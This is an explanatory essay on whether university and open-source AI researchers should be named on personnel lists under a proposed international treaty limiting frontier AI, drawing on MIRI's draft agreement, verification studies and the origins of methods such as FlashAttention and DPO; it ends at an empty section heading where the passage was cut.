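# Whether academic and open-source AI researchers should fall under treaty personnel lists

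## Personnel lists and the draft agreements that would use them

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time, such as the large language models behind current chat assistants and coding tools. Some researchers want governments to limit the development of these models by international agreement, much as treaties limit nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments that signed such an agreement would want to check on one another, and could do so partly by tracking what experts are doing. A personnel list would help with this. It is a register of named individuals whom a state declares to a treaty body because of their knowledge or work. A covered person is anyone the agreement requires a state to list.

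No agreement limiting frontier AI is in force, so no personnel list exists under one. Staff at the companies that build the largest models would be the obvious people to list first. The case is less clear for a professor who studies training methods, a doctoral student, a visiting researcher, a volunteer who contributes code to a public AI project, or someone whose paper companies later relied on. Whether they belong on the list depends largely on what the agreement restricts, which drafters decide based on how developers build these models.

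### Why a limit on computation leaves a gap

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for each input. Developers train it by running data through it and adjusting the parameters a little at a time until its predictions improve. The result depends on computation, data and algorithms. Computation is the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Data is the text, code, images and machine-generated examples the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods for designing the network, updating the parameters, dividing the work among chips, and training the model further afterwards.

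Most proposals begin with computation because governments can see it. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 percent. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI's researchers regard superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. The November 2025 paper contains the full text of a model treaty with commentary on each article.

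Algorithms are much harder to observe. One may be only a few lines of code or an idea in a paper, and anyone can use it once it is published. If a treaty capped computation but not research, researchers could keep finding ways to get more out of the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP because its drafters think models of that size are dangerous. After one year at that rate, a developer could match the forbidden model with about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP and stay under the cap. After a little over four years, 10^22 FLOP would be enough.

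The MIRI authors worry about sudden advances as well as steady improvement. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 by one estimate. That is roughly two years of normal progress in a single step, and another such step could come with little warning. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than current methods, in which case rules about chips would miss it. The MIRI authors think such a project might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware, which fits a university group better than a large company.

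Another way to deal with better algorithms is to keep lowering the compute cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) prohibits AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulates those above 10^21, and has member states meet at least once a year to revise the upper limit as methods improve. It doesn't restrict research, so the treaty body has little reason to know who the researchers are. An academic would come under its rules by developing or using a large enough system, regardless of what he or she knew. But a limit that fell by two thirds a year would eventually reach ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main argument for restricting research as well as compute, though they call research restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea".

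### Thresholds and clusters in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft creates a coalition led by the United States and China, which form its Executive Council. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body runs inspections and maintains the technical definitions. The rules for training depend on the size of the run.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
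| Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors; approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The drafters allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, and they describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, both above the upper limit. Anyone can already download these models because they have open weights, meaning that their developers published the trained parameters. The drafters concede that no treaty could stop people from using such models, but the rule in the last row of the table would limit how far anyone could improve them.

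A separate rule requires any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to be housed in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full capacity, they would reach the 10^22 reporting threshold in about a week and the 10^24 prohibition in about two years, so the drafters consider it safe to leave smaller clusters unmonitored. According to a footnote in MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, 16 is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab. A department with two eight-H100 servers would be at the limit, and a third server in the same building would put it over.

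So the draft would affect universities through their equipment before any question of listing their staff arises. It would also affect their experiments. A professor with a new training method could not use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body had added it to its list of approved techniques. Below that level, the run itself would need no approval. But many new ideas first appear in small experiments, and the hardware rule weakens if those experiments succeed, because the same work then needs fewer chips. If efficiency tripled each year, work that takes 16 H100s today would take about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so on those figures a single ordinary PC could do the work within five years.

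### Two versions of Article VIII

Article VIII of the draft restricts research. States must monitor "controlled" research and open it to review, and they must prevent "prohibited" research. They also may not assist prohibited research, including by teaching or supervising. The article has two versions that differ considerably in scope. One is in the MIRI paper, and the other is in an annotated treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues against building superintelligence.

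Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft restricts any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models, however small, that would raise capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It also restricts training methods designed for consumer hardware and all research into AI approaches other than machine learning. It has no exception for narrow applications. The MIRI paper's version restricts only research that would materially advance the world toward superintelligence or undermine verification. A better training method counts only if it would "significantly increase model capabilities" toward superintelligent performance or "dramatically reduce" the computation required. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

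A hypothetical but ordinary paper shows how the two texts differ. A doctoral student and her supervisor devise a new optimizer, the rule that decides how far to move each parameter at each step of training. They test it on a small language model with eight chips, and it reaches the same accuracy as the standard rule with 10 percent less computation. They post the paper and the code online. Under the website's text, this is restricted research, because the MIRI paper's definition of frontier methods includes optimizers by name and a 10 percent saving makes AI development more efficient. The technical body would still have to decide whether to monitor such work or ban it. Under the MIRI paper's own Article VIII, the work is probably unrestricted, because few people would call 10 percent dramatic. If the saving were 90 percent, both texts would restrict the work.

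The narrower wording exempts ordinary efficiency papers, so it lets through much of the slow progress the article is meant to stop. If the savings from separate papers multiply, ten or eleven papers like this one produce the threefold annual gain that Scher and colleagues give as their first reason for restricting research. In practice savings often overlap, so the real number would be higher. Broader wording that catches each small gain, however, would cover a large part of the normal output of machine-learning departments.

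Neither boundary would be fixed. In the MIRI draft, the technical body can redefine restricted research, subject to a veto by the United States or China, and its director can make urgent changes alone for thirty days. Both versions also list the design of more efficient AI chips and advances in making them, so a university's electrical engineering group could be doing restricted research without ever training a model. The MIRI paper limits its restrictions to work that materially advances superintelligence or undermines verification, which might exempt some of these groups, but the drafters' commentary treats more efficient chips as a danger because they make a data centre easier to hide.

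### Whom Article IX reaches

Article IX requires each state to make a domestic agency responsible for knowing the researchers and organisations that work in areas adjacent to restricted research, and for explaining the restrictions to them. As international options, inspectors could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who now work in adjacent areas, monitor their employment status, and place auditors inside selected organisations. In the MIRI paper, the United States and China conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state may have someone in the room to prevent misconduct. Under this version, a professor in Toronto could face questions from Chinese officials about her group's unpublished work. In the *If Anyone Builds It* version, the treaty's own agency conducts the interviews, and the monitoring covers researchers' jobs and also their "whereabouts",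 a word the MIRI paper does not include.

Neither version defines "adjacent", which makes Article IX wider than Article VIII and partly undoes the narrowing described above. The student with the 10 percent optimizer may be free to continue under the narrower Article VIII, but her work is surely adjacent to what it restricts, so she could still face interviews and job monitoring. The phrase "previously worked" also covers someone who wrote one paper on large-scale training years ago and now works on crop forecasting.

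Neither version defines a personnel list. An agency could hardly monitor the jobs of people it had not identified, so it would need some sort of domestic register. The drafters do not settle whether the names would go to the treaty body, and from there to Washington and Beijing. Article V requires each state to submit a register of its chip clusters, with location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and to update it every 90 days, but neither version requires anything comparable for people. The drafters think monitoring the relevant researchers is manageable because they probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

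A declared list would give inspectors the names of people to interview and a record of where each worked, and on what, when the agreement began. Inspectors could then compare a person's answers from one year to the next, or compare the accounts of two people from the same laboratory. Without a list, they would depend on the host state to choose whom they met.

A list would also let a treaty body notice when researchers disappear from public work. A state that wanted a secret AI project would need skilled people, and some of them would have to leave their visible jobs. If a listed researcher stopped publishing and no employer reported her, inspectors would have a reason to ask where she had gone. Academics are unusually easy to track because their papers and affiliations are public, and a foreign government could check the list against the literature without anyone's permission. A disappearance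 is weak evidence of a secret project, though, because people also stop publishing when they take leave, fall ill, change careers or join companies that publish little. A determined state could also keep a name on a university payroll as cover.

The third use is to tell researchers which work is restricted. They can obey a rule only if they know it applies to them, and the boundary of restricted research would shift over time. MIRI expects that most researchers want to remain law-abiding and employed, so keeping them informed might prevent more violations than interviews would detect. A list for this purpose could be long, because the people on it would have to do little.

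### What listing could require

Those uses call for different duties, which appear separately in the proposals. The fullest inventory is *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), a June workshop paper by the lead author of the MIRI draft. It catalogues 28 mechanisms but leaves open exactly which research a treaty would ban. Eight, including whistleblower channels, interviews, search warrants and sting operations, target covert projects. Twelve apply to declared high-risk organisations, five apply to the use of declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

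His paper comes closer to a personnel list than the treaty text does. He expects an agreement to require high-risk organisations and individuals to "declare themselves" to the verification authorities and accept monitoring. He calls a researcher high-risk if they are relatively likely to carry out restricted research that matters, for instance because they have the expertise or because their lawful work resembles it. These researchers would report themselves, rather than being named by the state as they would be under a personnel list.

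| Duty | What the researcher would have to do | Closest existing proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Being named | Appear on a register | Self-declaration by high-risk individuals (Scher) |
| Reporting changes of job | Tell an agency about each move or departure | Monitoring of employment status (Article IX, both versions) |
| Interviews | Answer inspectors' questions about current and past work | Article IX, both versions; Scher |
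| Registering research plans | Submit projects before starting them | Pre-registration for high-risk researchers (Scher) |
| Review before publication | Submit results and wait for clearance | Pre-publication review for high-risk researchers (Scher) |

The duties become more burdensome further down the table. Being listed on a register takes little of a professor's working time. Review before publication could delay a thesis or a conference paper. Screening research plans would be slow too, and also unreliable because, as Scher himself observes, a project's effects are hard to predict. His catalogue includes heavier measures, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secured workplaces without personal phones. A treaty need not impose all these duties together. It could list many people and require almost nothing of most of them, or list a few hundred and impose every duty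 in the table. Objections to prior review of academic papers therefore do not by themselves count against listing academics.

Scher designs his mechanisms around three kinds of violator, and a personnel list would work differently against each. The most dangerous is a state running a secret national project. Such a state writes its own list and can leave names off, so other governments would need publications, intelligence and whistleblowers to check whether the list was complete. Established AI developers, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, are well known and generally obey the law. A list would help organize the monitoring of their staff, which would happen at the company's offices anyway.

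The last group is "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers". Scher says they may be motivated by ideology and would probably make progress, "if at all", slowly, with contributions from many people, or through a new approach to AI. This is a weak reason to list every academic. A person set on breaking the rules would not declare himself, and his state might not know to name him. Scher suggests that such people could reveal themselves by publishing. To notice, a treaty body would need to read the literature, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does in its nuclear safeguards work. A register of authors would help only afterwards, when inspectors want to know who an author worked with and where those people are now.

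All of this assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. He argues that once models can do the work of experts, a secret project will need computing power but hardly any scientists, so a register of scientists will give much less warning. A list may therefore become less useful while still burdening the people named on it.

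### Other verification studies and the state of the talks

Other work on verification gives academics little attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of checking, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. It rates the effectiveness of interviews as unclear, since that depends on how well the people involved can lie. The paper covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and says that oversight on this scale need not intrude on smaller activities. Most university groups would fall outside it. But the paper deals with verifying rules about large-scale training and deployment, not a ban on ideas, so its silence about professors does not count against listing them under a treaty like MIRI's.

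*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic about readiness, rating both interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. The interviews would be with "personnel working on AI development", a phrase that may or may not include university groups. The two assessments are compatible because this rating concerns whether states could set up interviews quickly, while Baker and colleagues were judging whether the interviews would catch anyone.

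Governments are nowhere near negotiating these details. After the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington in late September 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he was previewing another Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a regional summit scheduled for 18 and 19 November.

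Neither government's announcements include limits on training or research. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two countries to discuss comprehensive AI governance. One of them, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, thought the September results might already be close to the most that was possible in the current relationship.

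## What university labs and open-weight projects contribute to frontier AI

Companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent the year before, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. But developers build each model from dozens of methods, many of them taken from other people's papers. A frontier-relevant method is any technique that makes frontier models more capable or cheaper to build, wherever it was invented. If companies invented all of these methods, a personnel list of company staff would be enough, so the argument for listing academics depends on how many of the methods come from universities.

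### The origins of 36 methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced the methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3 back to the papers that introduced them. Peter Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft agreement with three others. He chose these models because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers described the training in detail. He counted a method only if the developers had used it in these models or in the versions they built on, however famous the paper that introduced it. He counted 36 methods, of which 24 were in Llama 3, 17 were in DeepSeek-V3, and five were in both.

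All 36 concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They include the transformer, optimizers, and methods for splitting text into fragments and dividing training among many chips.

For each paper, Barnett added up the computation used to train every model, including those trained only to test the effect of removing a component. He separately calculated hardware capacity from the number and type of chips, and sometimes asked the authors for missing details. "Attention Is All You Need", the original transformer paper, used a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP for training, all on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

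Barnett found that about half of the methods fell below either of two limits: the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or the capacity of eight H100s. Scher later rounded the first limit to 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s at full capacity could perform in about a day and a half. In Barnett's table, 18 of the 36 methods fell below 10^21 FLOP.

Only about a dozen of the 36 methods met both the computation and hardware conditions, so "half" overstates what a group with eight H100s could have done. Nine papers used almost no computation, mostly because they introduced a faster way to do the same arithmetic and needed only a few training steps to test it. Five of those nine still needed more than eight H100s' worth of hardware because their methods coordinated many chips, and one used the equivalent of nearly 480. Barnett has no hardware figure for 13 methods, 12 of which took more than 10^21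 FLOP.

The limits in the MIRI draft would have stopped few of these projects. Twenty-four of the 36 papers each used less than 10^22 FLOP across all their experiments, so none of their runs could have reached the draft's reporting threshold.

Barnett also labels each paper as industrial or academic. Seven are academic.

| Academic method | Year | What it does | Computation (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
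|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | 2014 | Gives groups of threads on a chip different jobs | Negligible | Under 0.01 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| AdamW | 2017 | Updates the parameters | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Keeps signals inside the network at a steady size | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up the attention step | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
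| Context parallelism | 2023 | Spreads long texts across chips | 9.7 × 10^20 | 400 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | Finishes training on better text | 1.25 × 10^23 | Not given |

A list of company staff alone would have missed the researchers who developed about one method in five. Three H100s would have been enough hardware for the first five of these seven methods. Two of the seven, byte-pair encoding and AdamW, are in both models. However, the count gives every method equal weight, and the transformer, which matters more than most of the others combined, came from Google.

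Barnett acknowledges that his catalogue counts only the experiments that researchers reported. It omits the failed experiments before them and later work by other groups that confirmed a method on larger models, so developing the methods took more resources than his figures show. He also could not examine closed models, whose developers may rely more on their own methods. But companies tend to cite their own work, which may make outsiders look less important than they were. DeepSeek, for example, developed five of the 17 methods listed for its model.

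The trend is against universities because new methods are using more computation. Among papers that used more than a negligible amount, the computation behind a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity grew about twofold. If that continued to 2028, the median method would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Four of the 15 methods from before 2022 are academic, against three of the 21 since, though these numbers are too small to establish a decline. Barnett also thinks that researchers short of computing power would turn to ideas that need less of it, so a strict cap might produce more of the kind of work universities can do.

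### FlashAttention

FlashAttention came from a group at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo. It speeds up attention, the step in a transformer where each token (a word or part of a word) takes in information from the others. The network gives every token three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of tokens by comparing one's query with the other's key. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values.

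A text of N tokens has about N² scores. For 8,000 tokens that is 64 million scores, which take up 128 megabytes at two bytes each, and a model repeats the calculation many times in every layer. An Nvidia A100, a common chip when the group was working, has only about 20 megabytes of its fastest memory, spread over its processing units. Standard programs therefore wrote all the scores to the chip's larger, slower memory and read them back, so the processors spent much of their time waiting.

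The group's program works through the grid in blocks small enough for the fast memory:

1. It loads one block of queries, keys and values and computes the scores for that block.
2. It averages the values in the block, using those scores as weights, and then discards the scores.
3. It merges the result with a running average and goes on to the next block.

The merging step is clever because it combines the results from separate blocks, even though softmax seems to need all of a token's scores at once. Suppose the exponentials of the scores in the first block add up to S₁ and the average for that block is O₁, with S₂ and O₂ for the second. The correct output for both blocks is (S₁O₁ + S₂O₂) / (S₁ + S₂). If S₁ is 6, O₁ is 2, S₂ is 2 and O₂ is 10, the output is 32/8, or 4. The program only has to carry forward one sum and one average. When it needs the scores again during training to adjust the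 parameters, it recomputes them, which is quicker than fetching them from slow memory.

FlashAttention, a method developed mainly at Stanford, gives the same results as standard attention, apart from rounding, but computes them faster. The group reported training GPT-2 up to three times as fast as with a standard implementation. Because the mathematics is unchanged, they didn't need a frontier-sized model to show that the method was safe to use. Meta adopted it for Llama 3.

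*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites FlashAttention as an advance that saves time and energy without reducing the FLOP count. Read literally, the narrower Article VIII in the MIRI paper, which counts operations, would therefore miss it. The broader version in *If Anyone Builds It* would clearly cover it.

### Direct preference optimization

Barnett's catalogue covers nothing after pretraining and therefore omits one of the best-known university contributions of recent years. After pretraining, a model can continue a text but often answers questions poorly, so developers train it further on human judgments about which of two answers is better.

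The established way to train a model on human preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the main model to score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This is expensive because several models must run at once, and it can be unstable.

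In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed that developers could skip both the reward model and the answer-writing. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rests on a short derivation. Call the starting model's probability of giving answer y to question x π₀(y|x), the reward r(x,y) and the strength of the penalty β. The best possible model under the old objective is then

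π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β × log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is practically impossible to calculate, because it sums over every possible answer. But the standard model of human choice uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B becomes

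σ(β × log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β × log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Every term is now something the model itself can supply. Training means adjusting the model until this formula gives high probabilities to the choices people actually made.

Before training, the model is identical to its starting version, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 50 percent. If training makes the preferred answer 20 times as likely as it was and the rejected one a fifth as likely, the formula gives about 61 percent when β is 0.1.

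The Stanford group tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters, using tasks such as summarising posts and holding a conversation. Two of the models, GPT-J and Pythia, came from EleutherAI, an open research collective that publishes its models for anyone to use, so the Stanford group did not have to pretrain a large language model itself. Meta later used DPO in training Llama 3. It reported that DPO took less computation than the reinforcement-learning method it had also tried, and produced models that followed instructions better.

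### Methods that pay off only at scale

Both examples suit university labs unusually well. Gundlach and colleagues, most of whom work at MIT, give a reason to think that others do not. They began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where the gain came from, they trained small transformers with one modern component at a time replaced by its older equivalent, and measured how much more computation each model needed to reach the same accuracy.

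Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their benefits overlapped. A modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the network design that came before it. If the separate gains had multiplied, it would have been 21.7 times as efficient.

The researchers then repeated the comparison at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the larger training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and amount of training data, contributes a further factor of 3.7 at that size, and all the other improvements they tested contribute a combined 2.6. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer and Chinchilla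 scaling, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, whereas large open models have tens or hundreds of billions. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer trends by 25 percent, but a gap measured on tiny models may not hold for much larger ones. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers.

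If they are right, a new method is worth much more to a company than to a university. A university may also find it harder to recognise, because a method with a large benefit at 10^24 FLOP could look unremarkable at 10^18. A method that makes small models worse could still improve large ones, but a small group would probably abandon it.

Small groups can still invent scale-dependent methods. The transformer is the largest scale-dependent advance in the study, and its inventors developed it on eight chips. Its advantage over the LSTM was nearly eightfold even in tiny models, so a university lab could have seen it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, used two chips. He said research needs some computing power,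 but it is "far from obvious" that it needs the largest amount available.

Patel said that the transformer became standard only after researchers had confirmed it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. That is probably the best account of the division of labour. Chinchilla scaling is different because the research question was itself about scale. According to Barnett, Google DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP for that work.

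Researchers inside companies describe a similar process. Jeff Dean of Google told Patel in February 2025 that it helps to test 100,000 ideas on a problem a thousandth of the full size and then scale up the promising ones. His colleague Noam Shazeer said that even a brilliant researcher's surest idea has perhaps a 2 percent chance of working. Scher cites this interview as evidence that many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly. Dean doesn't quite say this, but Google would have little reason to pay for larger tests if small ones reliably predicted what works at full scale.

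Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who mostly named the computation needed for experiments as the main constraint on progress. One pointed out that learning from human feedback might do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2 and still work well on GPT-4. The sample is small and drawn from the interviewers' own networks, but the example explains why open weights matter so much to academics. A university group can download a capable model and study effects that don't appear in any model it could train itself.

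DeepSeek-V3 shows what a company can gain by developing methods at full scale. Its training took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B, which performs comparably or worse, took 30.8 million on better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports these figures, notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's, and credits the difference partly to three methods. Two of them are a compressed form of attention and a design that activates only part of the network for each token. According to Barnett's table, DeepSeek used more than 10^23 FLOP to develop its version of each. A university lab with 16 H100s would need about three months for one and nearly four for the other, running all its chips full-time on that work.

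### Data as a university contribution

The studies above focus on model design, but training data may matter as much. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, raises the possibility in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment comparing gains from public datasets with gains from published model recipes. The experimenters took one recipe and one dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in computation, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold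 increase.

A single H100 at full capacity can finish a run of 10^19 FLOP in under three hours, so work on data is well within a university's means. Much of the improvement came from better filtering, such as training a small program to recognise the web pages that help a model most. The compute-heavy academic entry in Barnett's table was also a data project. That paper claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for its dataset, although Gundlach and colleagues point out that most of the older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of one another.

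The experimenters warn that the factor of 12 may shrink in larger models, which have enough capacity to handle mediocre text. They also think their measure undervalues model design. Many design changes, such as FlashAttention, were useful because they let developers put far more computation into a single model, and a comparison at a fixed small budget misses that benefit. They did not test reinforcement learning, which they say produced much of the progress of the last two years.

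### Apertus and the draft thresholds

Universities differ widely in what they can run. In his interview with Sutskever, Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, at least 10,000 times the price of the 16 H100s in a well-funded university lab. The MIT experiments with 29-million-parameter models, which ran on a shared university supercomputer, are closer to normal academic practice than anything in DeepSeek's papers.

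A few academic groups have access to national supercomputers. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's Alps system has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a processor in the same class as the H100. The centre and Switzerland's two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, used it to train Apertus, an open-weight language model they released in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

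A standard approximation gives the computation. For each token, the program runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

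| Compared with | FLOP | Apertus 70B is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's reporting threshold | 10^22 | 630 |
| MIRI draft's prohibition | 10^24 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, as estimated by Scher and colleagues | 4 × 10^24 | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, as estimated by Scher and colleagues | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 |

The MIRI draft would have prohibited the Apertus training run, led by two public universities. Sixteen H100s would have needed more than twelve years to complete that run. Apertus is well behind DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and coding, even though its estimated training compute was higher. A model's abilities depend heavily on its data and post-training, and the FLOP count reflects little of either.

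Few people can run training on thousands of chips, and their skills would be valuable to a secret project, whoever employs them now. There is thus a stronger case for putting the Apertus engineers on a personnel list than for including most professors of machine learning. But the engineers would be easier to find without a list, because a treaty body that inspected large computing facilities would visit Alps and could ask there who had used it and for what.

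### Training across the internet

Inspections of large facilities rely on large training runs happening there. Decentralised training makes this less certain by spreading a run over computers in different places, connected by the ordinary internet.

Training one model across several sites is difficult because all the chips normally exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast cables between them. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then send out only the overall change in its parameters. The system combines the changes from all the sites, updates every copy and begins again.

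The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. At its peak the run used 14 groups of eight H100s on three continents. By the formula above, it took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. But each group of chips was half the size that the draft requires to be declared, so no one would have to declare them unless inspectors counted groups connected over the internet as one cluster.

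A larger run in 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, and let anyone with suitable hardware join over the internet. It used about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly half the level at which the draft prohibits training and about a thirteenth of the Apertus run. The developers describe it as the largest run of its kind.

These models are far from the frontier, but the research behind them matters to a treaty because it could make a large training run hard to find. Scher gives decentralised training as an example of work that governments might prohibit because it endangers verification, even if it makes no model more capable. On that reasoning, an academic who works on training over slow network connections could be a higher priority for a personnel list than one who works on better optimizers.

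### The lag behind closed models

Most academics use open-weight models rather than develop them, and the gap between these models and the best closed ones limits what academics can study. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by about three months on average. The estimate compares capability scores, so it indicates how soon an open model matched a closed one on tests, but it is weak evidence of whether the open model's developers could have taken the lead.

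Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta trained most of the strongest open-weight models, and their employees would already be on a list of company staff. A short lag between open-weight models and the frontier therefore does not show that volunteers or universities are close to the frontier, but it makes it easier for them to contribute. A doctoral student can download a model that cost millions of dollars to train, test a new way of improving it on a few chips, and get results that a frontier company would take seriously. DPO was developed this way, with much weaker models than those available now.

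### Work that needs no large cluster

The examples above suggest which kinds of contribution a small group can make, and at what point it would need someone else's computers.

| Kind of work | Example | Why small experiments are enough to begin | What needs larger ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster ways to do the same arithmetic | FlashAttention | The output is unchanged, so a short test can show that the method works | Methods for coordinating hundreds of chips |
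| Optimizers and network components | AdamW, RMSNorm | Small models show whether there is a gain | Confirming that the gain persists in large models |
| Preparing text and filtering data | Byte-pair encoding | Short runs can compare one dataset with another | Finding out how much filtering large models need |
| Training after pretraining | DPO | The group can start from an open-weight model | Comparing the method with alternatives on frontier models |
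| New network designs | The transformer | A large advantage may show up in small models | Detecting an advantage that appears only at scale |

Rules for dividing a very large training budget between model size and data need large experiments from the start because they can't be checked any other way. The same is often true of complicated designs such as DeepSeek's. Companies will probably keep doing most of this work.

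A department with eight H100s could do the kinds of work in the table and produce a method that a frontier developer adopts, without training a model that a treaty body would hear about. The MIRI draft would not require it to declare its chips, and nobody would inspect it. Until its researchers published, a treaty body could learn what they were doing only by knowing who they were and asking them.

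## The fundamental-research exclusion and whether it suits an AI agreement

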